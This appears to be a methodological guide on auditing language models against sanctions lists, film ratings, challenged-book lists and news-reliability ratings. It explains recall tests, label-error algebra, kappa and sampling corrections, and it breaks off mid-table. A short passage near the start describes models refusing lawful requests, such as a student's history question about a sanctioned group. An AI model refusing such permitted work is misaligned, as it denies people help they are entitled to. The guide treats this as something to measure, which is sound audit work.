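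An auditor can replace "bad actor" with a more precise label, such as "listed by the United States for drug trafficking", by keeping the legal details in the OpenSanctions database. Its *Sanctions programs* gives a separate code to each legal basis, such as section 219 of the US Immigration and Nationality Act for foreign terrorist organisations. Other codes cover drug trafficking, the International Criminal Court and China's countermeasures against Western countries.

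### Testing whether a model knows and follows the law

Sanctions lists are excellent answer keys for questions about a particular jurisdiction's law on a particular date. "Was HTS on the US Treasury's SDN list on 1 April 2026?" has one right answer, even if politics influenced the listing.

Testing whether a model follows the law requires giving it more information. An auditor could tell the model that it works for an American bank, give it the date and the relevant list entries, and ask whether a payment may go through. The list alone won't always determine the answer, because American rules also block unlisted companies that are at least half owned by sanctioned parties, and the Treasury licenses some payments to listed parties. Whoever writes the answer key should therefore apply all of these rules to each case.

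The test also needs requests that the law allows, such as a student asking for a history of HTS or a journalist asking for help preparing questions for one of its former commanders. A model that refuses these requests because they mention the group is applying a restriction that the sanctions don't contain. With both kinds of case, an auditor could report, for example, that a model stopped 96 of 100 prohibited payments and helped with 90 of 100 lawful requests under American law as it stood on 1 April 2026.

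## Telling a model's memory of a list from its own judgement

A model can give the right answer about a listed group, film or book without weighing what the group did or what the work contains. Film ratings, book challenges and sanctions designations are public, and journalists and campaigners often write about them. Remembering an item's status from this coverage is list recall.

Yu and colleagues think this happened with their challenged books. Press releases and news stories link a title to the objections against it, so a model learns the link early. In their account, later training changes how cautiously the model expresses the link but doesn't erase it. Their experiment could not test this explanation.

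A model may have learned from its training data that people objected to *Lolita*, and it may also have learned the plot. If it has learned the plot, it can judge the book for itself even when the prompt contains only the title. An auditor therefore has to separate the model's memory of objections to a book from its memory of the book's contents, and both from the information in the prompt.

### How much models remember

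*Evaluating Multimodal Narrative Understanding of Popular Hollywood Films* (Bamman, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses 779 multiple-choice questions about 61 films, all from 1963 or earlier. Given only a film's title and year, three leading models answered 38.8% to 40.7% correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. They did better on questions about topics that critics discuss, such as symbolism, than on questions about specific visual details. Age ratings are probably easier to remember than either, because many websites print them next to the title.

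Nayeem and colleagues found that all five models they tested predicted a film's genres better from its title and year than from its full subtitles. The difference ranged from 2.5 to 11.0 points on a 100-point accuracy measure.

Models also remember parts of standard tests. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) sampled questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, and found signs of memorisation for 72.5% of them on average across six models. That figure includes partial matches, some of which could be good guesses. But rewording the questions also lowered accuracy, by about 20 points in law and ethics.

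Other tests have found little sign of recall. *KMMMU* (2026), a benchmark of Korean exam questions, gave three models the first 35% of a question and asked for the rest. Adding the exam's name and year did not clearly improve the completions. But *FictionalQA* (2025) points out that models very often learn facts without memorising any document word for word. A book's place on a list is one short fact, so a model could know it without being able to recite a line of the book.

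### Hiding the name, then showing only the name

The simplest test compares a model's answers with and without the item's name:

1. Take a passage from each listed and unlisted book, and remove the title, the author and the characters' names.
2. Ask the model whether a parent should know anything before a 14-year-old reads it.
3. In a new conversation, ask the same question with only the title and author.
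4. In another new conversation, ask the model to identify each passage, and analyse the ones it recognises separately.

If the model warns more about listed books than unlisted ones even when it can't identify them, it is reacting to something in the text. If it does so only when given the titles, it is using something it remembers, which could be the listing or the books' contents.

Step 4 is necessary because a model can recognise a famous passage from its wording alone. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) recovered large parts of some well-known books from models, including works by J. K. Rowling and J. R. R. Tolkien. Removing names automatically is also unreliable. In *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026), the software missed 10% to 13% of the names, and some people were identifiable from a description alone.

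An auditor can also replace names instead of removing them. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (Kang, Gong et al., 2026) tested models on what characters in a famous Chinese television drama really meant by their polite remarks. When the researchers gave the characters new names, Qwen3.8-Max's accuracy fell from 67.9% to 58.2%. A small model trained for the task stayed at about 64%, so the new names had not made the dialogue harder for every model. Qwen had probably relied partly on its memory of the characters.

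Nayeem and colleagues swapped the names of two main characters in each of 20 films, and all five models then described the stories less accurately. The drop was clear only for the two strongest models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. These two may have been remembering the original plots, but a swap can also make dialogue confusing, for instance when other characters call a man "Mum".

An auditor could test how much recognising a film helps a model predict its age ratings by asking for all ten countries' ratings from the title and year alone. If Gemini still matched about 78% of them, its score with subtitles would be poor evidence that it can judge a film from its dialogue.

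The auditor could then drop the films whose ratings a model gets right from the title alone. Bamman and colleagues did this with their questions, discarding 151 of 779 to bring the title-only score down to about 25%. With film ratings, this would also remove films whose ratings are easy to guess, such as a cartoon for small children, and leave an unusually difficult set.

### A worked example with passages and titles

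Suppose an auditor tests a model on 200 listed and 200 unlisted books, once by giving it the title and once by giving it a passage without naming the book. These figures are invented.

| What the model receives | Listed books (% with a warning) | Unlisted books (% with a warning) | Gap (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Title and author | 42 | 30 | 12 |
| Unnamed passage | 24 | 20 | 4 |

The gap is 8 points larger with titles, which suggests that two-thirds of the gap with titles depends on the model's memory of the books. Those 8 points don't necessarily come from recall of the list, because a passage leaves out most of the book as well as the title. If a novel has one explicit scene in chapter 12 and the auditor chose a page from chapter 3, a model that sees only the passage has nothing to warn about. Given the title, it may recall the scene and reasonably mention it.

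The 4-point gap isn't purely a reaction to the text either, if the model recognised some of the passages. With one reply per book, the 8-point difference has a margin of error of about 12 points if we treat the two tests as independent. Using the same books in both tests should narrow that margin, as would asking several questions about each book.

A third condition would help to explain the 8-point difference. The auditor could have readers write a full account of each book's contents, including the scene in chapter 12, without naming the book. If the gap were then 10 points, content missing from the passages would explain 6 of the 8 points, leaving 2 for the listing, the author's reputation and anything else the title brings to mind. If the gap stayed at 4 points, list recall would be a much stronger explanation.

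### Items listed after the model's training

A model can't have memorized a rating issued after its training data ends. An auditor can switch off web search and compare the model's accuracy on films rated before and after that date. A large drop on the later films suggests that the model was recalling earlier ratings, while similar accuracy suggests that recall adds little.

In *ECP-Bench*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with questions about marketing films, games and music. GPT-5.5 scored 72.9% on items released before December 2023 and 55.0% on items from 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 73.7% to 54.5%. Two small models that the researchers had trained for these tasks fell by less than 5 points, from just over 69%, so harder questions alone probably don't explain the larger drops. The small models were behind on the old items but about 10 points ahead on the new ones,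 so testing only old items would have ranked the models in the wrong order.

The drop can also be small. *Towards Comprehensive Mobile Application Testing for User-centric Feature Coverage* (2026) measured how often an AI testing system found the features mentioned in app reviews. The system covered 58.8% of the older reviews and 55.0% of those written after the model's training, and the researchers concluded that memory contributed little.

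With film ratings, the auditor also has to account for changes in the boards' standards and for sequels, whose ratings are easy to guess. Book lists allow a better comparison because old books are still being added to them. A model trained before *Jane Eyre* entered PEN America's count can't have memorised that entry, though its training data may have covered the novel thoroughly.

An auditor could collect several hundred books that were added to a banned-book list after the model's training ended, and match them with equally famous unlisted books that have similar content. If the model produces more warnings about the listed books, recall of their listing can't be the reason, although its training data may have covered earlier local disputes over them. Recall becomes the likelier explanation if the extra warnings appear only for books listed before training ended.

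### False listings and invented books

An auditor can also change an item's stated status and see whether the model's verdict changes. Haverals and Martin (2025) did something similar with authorship labels in *The human-authorship halo*. They showed 13 models pairs of passages, one by the French writer Raymond Queneau and one by GPT-4, and asked which better matched a given style. The models chose the GPT-4 passage 49.4% of the time without labels, 29.8% with correct labels and 64.1% with swapped labels. The labels shifted people's choices in the same direction, but by less than half as much.

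For a book audit, the procedure would be:

1. Choose complete short texts that the model can't have seen, such as unpublished picture-book stories.
2. Ask whether a school library should add a warning, without mentioning any list.
3. In separate conversations, repeat the question with a false statement that the American Library Association lists the book as frequently challenged, and with a statement that nobody has challenged it.

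If the false listing leads to more warnings, the model is giving weight to the listing even though it has the whole text. A remembered listing could then affect its verdict on a real book, but the test doesn't show that it does. If the warnings don't change, the model may be ignoring the list or treating the statement as false. The texts need to be complete because a listing is useful evidence about any pages the model hasn't been given.

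The effect may be much smaller than in the Queneau experiment. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) attributed the same statements to a person or an AI, and this generally changed models' agreement only slightly. For OpenAI's o3-mini, naming either kind of author raised agreement by less than 1%.

An auditor can rule out memory of a particular list entry by using invented books. For example, the auditor could write two versions of a story about a child's first day at school, one with a mother and father and one with two mothers, and keep everything else the same. A model that recommends a warning only for the second version may still have learned, from the list as a whole or from news about other books, that people object to stories like this one.

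### Asking for the status directly

The auditor can ask the model whether each book is on the list, in a separate conversation from the audit questions. The wording has to leave both answers open, unlike the catalogue question in the restricted-books study, which presupposed that the book had been challenged. The auditor then calculates the warning gap separately for books whose status the model identifies correctly and for those it doesn't.

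If the gap is 15 points for known books and 3 for unknown ones, recall may be responsible, though the known books are probably also more famous and the model may know more about their contents. Similar gaps in both groups would count against recall. *AgentIdeaBench* (2026), which tests models on proposing research ideas, used a similar check, asking models to recite the background and references of the target papers. Models that could recite more scored slightly lower (a correlation of −0.32), so memory did not visibly help them.

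The questions should include made-up titles, because a model that answers "yes" about every controversial-sounding book will otherwise appear to have memorised the list. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) shows why such controls matter. Two models had to pick the original description of a place from altered versions. GPT-6 Luna succeeded 26.1% of the time and Jev-1.14 28.6%, slightly above the 25% expected by chance. They scored similarly, 26.0% and 30.6%, on descriptions that nobody had published, so the first scores are not evidence of memory.

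### Changing only the name

*A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, by Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, takes a different approach: the sentence stays fixed and only the name in it changes. The method has four steps:

1. Write a sentence that settles the answer whoever it is about. If a country's funding claims collapsed when its partners tried to verify them, the right label is "not credible" for Sweden and Algeria alike.
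2. Insert each name and record how likely the model is to choose each label. Favourable labels count as positive and unfavourable ones as negative.
3. Compare the score for each name with the scores for all the other names in the same sentence:

   bias = (score with this name − average score for all names) / standard deviation across names

4. Average the result over about 1,000 sentences for each task.

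The researchers used 984 politicians, 1,200 companies and the world's countries and territories. They repeated the test across 12 tasks, 16 models, three languages and four prompt formats, which produced 1.9 billion data points.

Sweden averaged +0.62 and North Korea −1.26. Left-wing and centrist politicians scored higher than right-wing ones. Scores also varied by task, with Israel averaging about +0.15 on three tasks but −0.43 when the question was whether a country had broken international law. Larger models showed more bias. Models trained to follow instructions showed less bias than the same models without that training.

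The scores show the direction of an effect better than its practical importance, because they are measured relative to the spread between names. If changing the country typically moves the chance of a "credible" label by 1 percentage point, North Korea's −1.26 is a shift of little more than 1 point. Elbouanani and colleagues also warn that the differences may reflect knowledge of the world rather than unfairness. They tested only how models with downloadable weights choose labels, so the results may not carry over to a chatbot's written advice.

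An auditor could adapt the method to sanctions by inserting the names of listed and unlisted companies into a sentence such as "X delivered the water pumps on time, and an inspector found no defects", then asking the model to rate the service. Legal status should not affect the rating, so a lower score for listed companies would be an effect of the name. Asking whether a bank may pay X would not work, because the listing should change that answer.

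The meaning of the result depends on which bank names the auditor chooses. Besides matching listed and unlisted banks by country and size, the auditor should ideally include banks that governments sanctioned only after the model's training ended. If these banks score as low as those listed earlier, the model is probably reacting to their reputation or business, since their listing came too late to be in the training data. If only the banks listed earlier score low, the cause could be the listing or the publicity around it. The auditor should report the raw change in the chance of each label beside the standardised score.

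For books, the sentence could report a review that praised the dialogue but called the ending rushed, and the model would rate how favourable the review was. Almost any novel could get such a review, so swapping the title wouldn't contradict what the model knows about the plot.

### When recall is part of what users receive

An audit of what users receive doesn't need to separate recall from judgement. Parents and teachers usually ask about a book by title, and Yu and colleagues chose books partly because such questions are common. A parent who asks about *And Tango Makes Three* gets the same warning whether it comes from recall of a news story or from the model's assessment of the two male penguins. An audit that claims only that users see more warnings about listed books should use titles, because unnamed passages would make it less realistic.

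Sometimes the user needs the model's memory of a list rather than its judgement. A librarian preparing for a school board meeting may want to know which books people have challenged elsewhere, and a model that gave its own judgement of each book instead would be less helpful.

This defence covers only items like the ones in the audit. A model that recalls film ratings may be no use for a film that opens next month, and a model that warns about books because they are on a list may not warn about an equally explicit novel that nobody has challenged. The cause also matters to a developer who wants to change the behaviour. Telling a model to ignore past controversies might remove warnings based on a remembered list, but it probably wouldn't help if the model also warns about an invented story with two mothers.

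## Calculating what label errors do to a result

An auditor who knows roughly how often a list is wrong, or how much listed and unlisted items differ in content, can calculate the likely effect on a result. Most of these calculations need only simple algebra, and the auditor can do them before testing a model.

### When the two groups differ in content

Suppose a model knows nothing about lists of challenged books and reacts only to what the books contain. It gives a warning in a share w1 of its replies about books with sexual content, and in a share w0 of its replies about other books. If a share p1 of the listed books have sexual content, the model's warning rate for listed books is a mixture of w1 and w0:

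listed rate = p1 × w1 + (1 − p1) × w0 = w0 + p1 × (w1 − w0)

The unlisted rate has the same form, with a share p0 in place of p1. Subtracting one from the other removes the lone w0:

gap = (p1 − p0) × (w1 − w0)

So the gap is the difference in content between the groups multiplied by the difference that content makes to the model's warnings.

Yu and colleagues estimated that 65% of their listed books and 5% of their unlisted ones contain sexual content, and found an average warning gap of 11.2 points between the two groups. Sexual content alone would explain this gap if a model's warning rate were 18.7 points higher for books with sexual content than for books without it (11.2 divided by 0.60, the difference between the two shares). A model that warned in about 51% of replies about books with sexual content and 32% of replies about the others would reproduce both groups' average warning rates,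 even if the list had no effect on its warnings. But the two content estimates are rough. If the true shares were 50% and 15%, the difference in warning rates between books with and without sexual content would have to be 32 points to explain the whole gap.

Suppose the researchers had picked more unlisted books with sexual content, so that these made up 25% of the unlisted group. The same model would show a gap of 0.40 × 18.7, or about 7.5 points, which is a third smaller than before.

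If being listed adds L points to the warning rate of every listed book, the formula becomes:

gap = (p1 − p0) × (w1 − w0) + L

An auditor can estimate w1 − w0 from the listed books alone, by comparing the roughly 130 with sexual content to the 70 without it. All of them are listed, so the listing can't explain a difference unless it affects the two kinds of book differently. If w1 − w0 were 10 points, sexual content would account for 6.0 points of the gap. The remaining 5.2 would come from the listing and anything else that differs between the groups, such as swearing or gay characters.

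Books in the wrong group have a similar effect. If people had challenged 10% of the "unlisted" books, and models treated those books like the listed ones, the observed gap would be 90% of the true one. An observed gap of 11.2 points would then mean a true gap of about 12.4.

### Random errors in a yes-or-no key

Now suppose the list is an answer key with two possible labels, such as "suitable" and "unsuitable". The model's true accuracy is a, and a share e of the labels are wrong. If the label errors are unrelated to the model's own mistakes, the model can score a point in two ways. It can be right on an item with a correct label, which happens in a × (1 − e) of cases. It can also be wrong on an item with a wrong label, because with only two options the two wrong answers must match. Adding these together gives:

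observed accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)

If 10% of the labels are wrong, a model with a true accuracy of 95% scores 85.5% + 0.5% = 86%. A model with a true accuracy of 90% scores 81% + 1% = 82%, and a perfect model scores 90%.

If 10% of the labels are wrong, the better model still comes out ahead on average, but its lead shrinks from 5 points to 4. Every difference is multiplied by 1 − 2e, where e is the share of labels that are wrong. If both models answer the same items, an auditor needs about 1.6 times as many items to detect the smaller lead with the same confidence. If 40% of the labels were wrong, the 5-point lead would shrink to 1 point.

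Lucky matches are less likely on a scale with more labels, such as film ratings. If a film is mislabelled in the key and the model also rates it wrongly, the two wrong ratings will often differ, so the model's score will be closer to a(1 − e).

Random errors matter most when the leading models are nearly tied, because a few wrong labels can then decide which comes first. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) corrected an existing benchmark that tests whether models can choose the intended meaning of a word. They changed 211 labels and removed 56 items. On the corrected version, the best models scored about 95%, and the top three model families were statistically indistinguishable.

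### Errors that a model shares with the list

The random-error formula fails when a model makes the same mistakes as the list. In an invented set of 100 items, 10 have the wrong label on the list. One model judges the items well, and another copies the list.

| | Model that judges the items | Model that copies the list |
|---|---:|---:|
| Right on the 90 correctly labelled items | 85 | 90 |
| Right on the 10 wrongly labelled items | 10 | 0 |
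| True accuracy (%) | 95 | 90 |
| Agreement with the list (%) | 85 | 100 |

The worse model scores 15 points higher than the better one. Adding more items of the same kind would only make the auditor more confident in the wrong ranking.

The formula still provides a check, because when errors are random, no model should score much above 1 − e, which is 90% here. A score well above that limit means the model is reproducing some of the list's mistakes.

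This appears to have happened with RVL-CDIP, a widely used collection of 400,000 scanned pages that models sort into 16 types, such as letters and invoices. Larson and Leach (2026) found in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* that about 10.5% of its labels are wrong, yet the best published score is 98.8%. If the test pages have the same error rate as the whole collection, about 105 of every 1,000 test labels are wrong. The top-scoring model disagreed with only 12 of every 1,000 labels, so it would have reproduced at least 93 of those 105 wrong ones.

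The model could easily have learned the errors, because researchers train and test on parts of the same collection. About 35% of the test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate among the training pages. The errors are also concentrated, affecting 31.3% of the pages labelled letters but only 1.5% of those labelled résumés.

A language model that has memorised an institutional list could repeat the list's errors. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) treats unusually frequent agreement with wrong labels as a possible sign that a model saw the benchmark in training or was tuned too closely to it. An auditor who finds 20 clear mistakes in a list can test a model on those items alone. If the model repeats 18 of the mistakes, memorisation is a likely explanation, though the model could also have misjudged the items for the same reasons as the people who made the list.

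A score can also stay almost the same while many individual marks change. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) corrected labels in image-recognition benchmarks. One model's score rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%, but 26% of its apparent errors were right and 13% of its apparent successes were wrong, so nearly 18 of every 100 answers changed status. The ranking of models was more stable, with a correlation of 0.90 between the original and corrected orders on one benchmark. An auditor who wants only a rough ranking can therefore tolerate more label errors than one who wants to know which items a model gets wrong.

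### Correcting agreement for chance

Cohen's kappa compares observed agreement with the agreement we would expect by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the score the model would get on average if someone shuffled its answers among the items. It equals the sum, over all labels, of the share of items the model gives that label times the share that have that label in the key. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

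A model that always gives the same answer gets a kappa of zero because shuffling its answers doesn't change how many match the ratings. For example, always answering "Tous publics" would match 72.0% of the French ratings in the film benchmark by Nayeem and colleagues. Chance agreement is also 72.0%, so kappa is 0 / 0.28 = 0.

The next table uses 100 invented films, of which 72 are open to all ages and 28 are restricted. Model A labels 60 films open to all ages, 56 of them correctly. Model B labels 45 open to all ages, 41 of them correctly. Both models correctly identify 24 of the 28 restricted films.

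| | Agreement (%) | Chance agreement (%) | Kappa |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Always "open to all" | 72 | 72.0 | 0.00 |
| Model A | 80 | 54.4 | 0.56 |
| Model B | 65 | 47.8 | 0.33 |

Model B matches fewer ratings than the constant answer, but its kappa is higher because its answers help distinguish restricted films from the rest.

Ordinary kappa treats all mistakes alike, although rating a 15 film as a PG is worse than rating it 12. Weighted kappa gives each mistake a penalty. *A simple squared-error reformulation for ordinal classification* (2016) sets out the common version, in which the penalty is the square of the number of steps between the two ratings:

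weighted kappa = 1 − (total penalty / total penalty expected by chance)

In a hypothetical set of 90 films, 30 each are rated PG, 12 and 15. Two models each get 20 films right at every rating, so both agree with the board on 67% of films and have an ordinary kappa of 0.50. A mistake of one step has a penalty of 1, and a mistake of two steps has a penalty of 4. The first model's 30 mistakes are all one step out, for a total penalty of 30. The second model rates ten PG films as 15s and ten 15s as PGs, and is one step out on ten 12s, for a total of 20 × 4 + 10 = 90. If each model splits its mistakes on the 12s evenly between PG and 15, randomly shuffling its answers among the films would give an average penalty of 110 for the first model and 130 for the second. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 30/110 = 0.73 for the first and 1 − 90/130 = 0.31 for the second.

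Neither kind of kappa shows whether a model is too strict or too lenient, or whether the list contains errors. A model that copies every entry, including the wrong ones, scores 1.

The raw agreement and the kappa also need to cover the same items. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 language models as judges of other models' answers. They report that a judge with 85% agreement on one benchmark has a kappa of about 0.48. Their raw agreement figure leaves out items that people judged a tie, which probably explains much of the difference. They attribute the difference to chance, but that would require chance agreement of about 71%, and they describe the benchmark's three labels as balanced, which would put it at about a third.

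### How high could a score go?

In *A First Dataset for Film Age Appropriateness Investigation*, an early study of film ratings, Mohamed and Ha (2020) tried to estimate the highest score a model could reach. Their best program used only dialogue and matched 79.3% of American ratings and 65.3% of British ones. Always guessing the most common rating would have matched 55% and 44%.

They had no data on how often raters at the same board agree with each other, so they trained another program to predict a film's American rating from its ratings in other countries, and did the same for Britain. It reached about 84% for American ratings and 80% for British ones, which they treated as performance ceilings.

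But the figures measure only how well other countries' ratings predict one country's ratings. A program that reads the dialogue could score higher, because it has information that foreign ratings may not contain, such as whether there is a second F-word.

A model can agree with a panel of human raters more often than two panels agree with each other. Suppose two panels each make the right yes-or-no decision 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They agree 82% of the time, when both are right (81%) or both are wrong (1%). A model that was always right would agree with either panel 90% of the time. A model could therefore score above 82% without memorisation or any special ability to predict one panel's mistakes.

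This calculation assumes each item has a right answer. On the hardest items in the word-meaning test, chance-corrected agreement among three expert reviewers was only 0.54. When Philippov and colleagues merged closely related meanings, both the experts' agreement and the models' accuracy rose. An auditor could similarly merge neighbouring age ratings when the difference between them doesn't matter to the audit.

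### Why 3,400 replies are not 3,400 cases

Yu and colleagues asked each model 17 questions about each of 200 listed books, which gives 3,400 replies per model. Their significance tests treat every reply as independent. But a model that warns a parent about *Lolita* will probably warn a teacher about it too, so the second reply adds less information than a reply about another book.

Let n be the number of replies per book and ρ (rho) the correlation between replies about the same book. If a single reply has variance v, the average of n replies has variance:

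(v / n) × [1 + ρ(n − 1)]

The part in square brackets is the design effect, a measure from survey research that *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) discusses in connection with tests of models' cultural values. Dividing the number of replies by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent cases. If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 0.3 × 16 = 5.8, so the 3,400 replies are equivalent to about 586 independent cases. That number would be 3,400 if ρ were zero, and only 200 if the replies about each book were all the same.

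The paper doesn't report the correlation, so 0.3 is only an illustration, but it shows which results are fragile. Claude's warning gap of 8.4 points has a margin of error of about 2.2 points if all the replies are independent and 5.4 points if they are equivalent to 586 independent cases per group. The gap is clearly above zero on either assumption. DeepSeek's hesitation gap of 1.9 points has a margin of 1.5 points on the first assumption and 3.7 on the second, so on the second it could easily be due to chance.

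Asking more questions about the same books would not help much. With ρ at 0.3, doubling the number of questions to 34 would raise the equivalent number of cases from 586 to 624, while doubling the number of books would raise it to 1,172. Extra questions are still useful for checking whether a result depends on wording.

The effect can be large. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) compared standard errors, which determine the margin of error, with and without an allowance for related questions. The allowance tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions about each passage, but increased it by only 10% on another reading test.

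The simplest remedy is to average the 17 replies about each book and calculate the margin of error from the 200 averages in each group. An auditor can also repeatedly resample whole books and recalculate the gap, as the software library *evalci* (2026) does. Both methods need a reasonable number of books. Didenko and colleagues mention about 50 clusters (here, books) as a standard minimum, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the usual margins of error for tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

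### Correcting a score with a small expert sample

An auditor can often correct a score without relabelling everything. Prediction-powered inference combines a large set of cheap labels with a small set of expert ones. For an audit, its simplest form is:

corrected score = average key mark on the unchecked replies + average of (expert mark − key mark) on the checked replies

Suppose a model gives 2,200 replies, each about a different film, and the auditor scores them all with a borrowed key. Experts then mark a random 200 without seeing the key. Of these 200 replies, 128 (64%) are right according to the key and 140 (70%) are right according to the experts. The two sets of marks differ on 20 replies, because the experts accept 16 that are wrong according to the key and reject 4 that are right according to it. On the other 2,000 replies, the score from the key is 66%. Adding the 6-point difference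 between the experts' score and the key's score on the checked replies gives a corrected score of 72%.

The margin of error is about 4.8 points, compared with 6.4 using only the 200 expert marks. The borrowed key therefore helps even though it is biased. Without the correction, the auditor would report 66% with a margin of about 2 points, which looks precise but excludes the corrected score. In all the applications tested in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), the ranges calculated from uncorrected predictions missed the true value.

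*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a more flexible version that multiplies the key's labels by a number λ (lambda). When λ is zero, the estimate uses only the expert labels. Any fixed λ gives an unbiased estimate, and a well-chosen one narrows the margin of error. According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), a key whose labels explain half the variation in the expert labels cuts the number of expert labels needed by roughly half.

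The method requires the checked replies to be a random sample of the replies in the audit, and the experts to mark what the audit claims to measure. If the experts only apply the film board's criteria, they will correct clerical mistakes in the ratings but not a construct mismatch. The standard formulas also assume independent replies, so an auditor with 17 replies per book should sample whole books and calculate the margin of error from book averages. The formulas become less accurate with fewer than 20 expert labels.

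An older correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, works backwards from the key's two error rates. Let q1 be the share of truly right replies that the key accepts, and q0 the share of truly wrong replies that it rejects. Then:

observed score = a × q1 + (1 − a) × (1 − q0)

Solving for the true accuracy gives:

a = (observed score + q0 − 1) / (q1 + q0 − 1)

In the film example, the key accepts 124 of the 140 replies that the experts call right, so q1 is 0.886. It rejects 56 of the 60 they call wrong, so q0 is 0.933. With an observed score of 66%, the corrected score is 0.593 / 0.819, or 72.4%, close to the other method's 72%. A smaller denominator would magnify errors in the observed score more. If it were 0.1, a 1-point error would become a 10-point error in the corrected score.

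Values of q1 and q0 measured on one model may not hold for another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how much they can differ when an AI judge does the marking. On biology questions, the denominator for one judge was 0.09 when it marked one model's answers and 0.38 when it marked another's. In one comparison, using the same error rates for two models ranked the worse one higher with high confidence.

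A borrowed key can cause the same problem. In the earlier 100-item example, q0 is 100% for the better model, because the key rejects all five of its wrong answers, and 0% for the copying model, because the key accepts all ten of its wrong answers. Each model therefore needs its own expert sample.

To save money, an auditor might ask experts to check only the items where a model and the list disagree. In the same example, this would raise the better model's score from 85% to its true 95%. The copying model never disagrees with the list, so the experts would check none of its answers and its score would stay at 100%.

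## Choosing between one list, several lists and fresh labels

The easiest way to choose an answer key is to write down the claim the audit is meant to support and ask what would make it true. For "The model knows which companies the US Treasury has sanctioned," the right key is the Treasury's list, because the claim is about what the Treasury did. Whether "The model gives parents good advice about novels" is true doesn't depend on what any institution has listed.

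| What the audit claims | Answer key | Role of the institutional list |
|---|---|---|
| The model knows a list or applies its rule | One list, as it stood on a stated date | It is the key |
| The model fits the norms of several places | One list for each place, scored separately | Each is the key for its own place |
| The model avoids harm or makes good moral judgements | New labels for that harm or judgement | It is a comparison |

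A test of one country's rule works better with that country's list alone. If Britain sanctions a company and the United States doesn't, the British entry is no evidence about American law.

An average over several lists can hide how well a model fits each culture. A model that applies American standards everywhere might match 90% of American film ratings and 50% of French ones, for an average of 70%. A model that matched 70% in each country would have the same average. Films that the ratings boards disagree on are the most useful, because they show which country's standard the model follows when nobody names a country.

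For harm and moral judgement, the auditor needs new labels made specifically for what the audit is testing. The list is still worth keeping, because comparing it with the new labels shows how inaccurate an audit based on the list would have been. If labelling every item costs too much, the auditor can label a random sample and use it to correct a score based on the list.

A list can also help researchers choose what to test, without being used to grade the answers. In *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) used Freedom House's internet-freedom scores to pick 12 countries, then collected 1,118 sensitive statements themselves. Fifteen models gave evasive or partial replies 14.3% of the time in German and 24.9% in Zulu. An error in a freedom score might have changed which countries they studied, but not how any reply was graded.

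### What a second list adds

News reliability is a good subject for comparing lists, because several organisations rate the same websites. NewsGuard, a company, scores sites from 0 to 100 on criteria such as whether they correct errors. Media Bias/Fact Check, an independent site, rates factual reporting and political bias.

Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, gave six models the homepage text of 2,286 news sites and asked whether each site was reliable. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the sites it rated unreliable. They agreed less often on the sites it rated reliable. Llama 4 Maverick called 35% of those unreliable, and GPT-4o mini called 32% unreliable.

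The researchers then checked 916 of the sites against Media Bias/Fact Check, which has a middle category. The models were often over 90% accurate on sites with low or high credibility. But GPT-4o mini classified 75% of the medium sites as unreliable and Llama 4 Maverick 77%, while Gemini 1.5 Flash split them more evenly. Using the second list revealed that the models have different thresholds for calling a site unreliable. An auditor who kept only the clear cases on which both lists agree would miss this difference, and the models would look more accurate and more alike.

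A second list can also show whether a finding depends on one organisation's definition. *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* (2024) classifies sites with both NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check for this reason.

*High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of ratings covering 11,520 sites. The correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, so the raters broadly agreed on which sites were better. They agreed much less on where to draw a line. On a scale from 0 to 1, a cut-off of 0.60 classes as low quality 80% of the sites that a panel of fact-checkers rated, but only 29% of those that Ad Fontes Media, an American rating company, rated.

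Part of that difference comes from the choice of sites, because 40 of the fact-checkers' 60 sites were hyperpartisan or published fake news. But the scales differ too. Lin and colleagues print ten examples with scores from both sources. At the same cut-off, seven of these count as low quality by the fact-checkers' scores and four by Ad Fontes Media's. The *Chicago Tribune* gets 0.58 from one source and 0.90 from the other. An auditor who switches lists and keeps the old cut-off may change the result without noticing.

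Unlisted sites can also get misleading scores. One of the six sources, the Iffy index, names only unreliable sites, so Lin and colleagues gave every site missing from it the top score. A site called whatdoesitmean therefore scores 1.00 on that measure, although the fact-checkers gave it 0 and Media Bias/Fact Check gave it 0.11.

Merging lists improves coverage but can combine lists that measure different things. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores* covers 24,000 sites in more than 100 countries. One of its sources is a ranking of the world's leading universities, and Science Feedback gives the maximum score to all 892 university sites in that ranking. That is reasonable for someone checking whether a link is credible, but an auditor who wants a sample of reliable news outlets would have to remove the universities.

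### Why agreement can't rule out a shared bias

If two organisations independently rate the same sites and get similar results, their ratings are probably reliable, but the organisations may still share a bias. For example, both might mark down sites that look amateurish even when the reporting is accurate.

Suppose the differences between sites' scores have three unrelated sources: the sites' real accuracy, a bias that all raters share, and errors peculiar to each list. In this invented example, two pairs of lists agree equally well:

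| | No shared bias | Shared bias |
|---|---:|---:|
| Variation due to real accuracy (%) | 80 | 50 |
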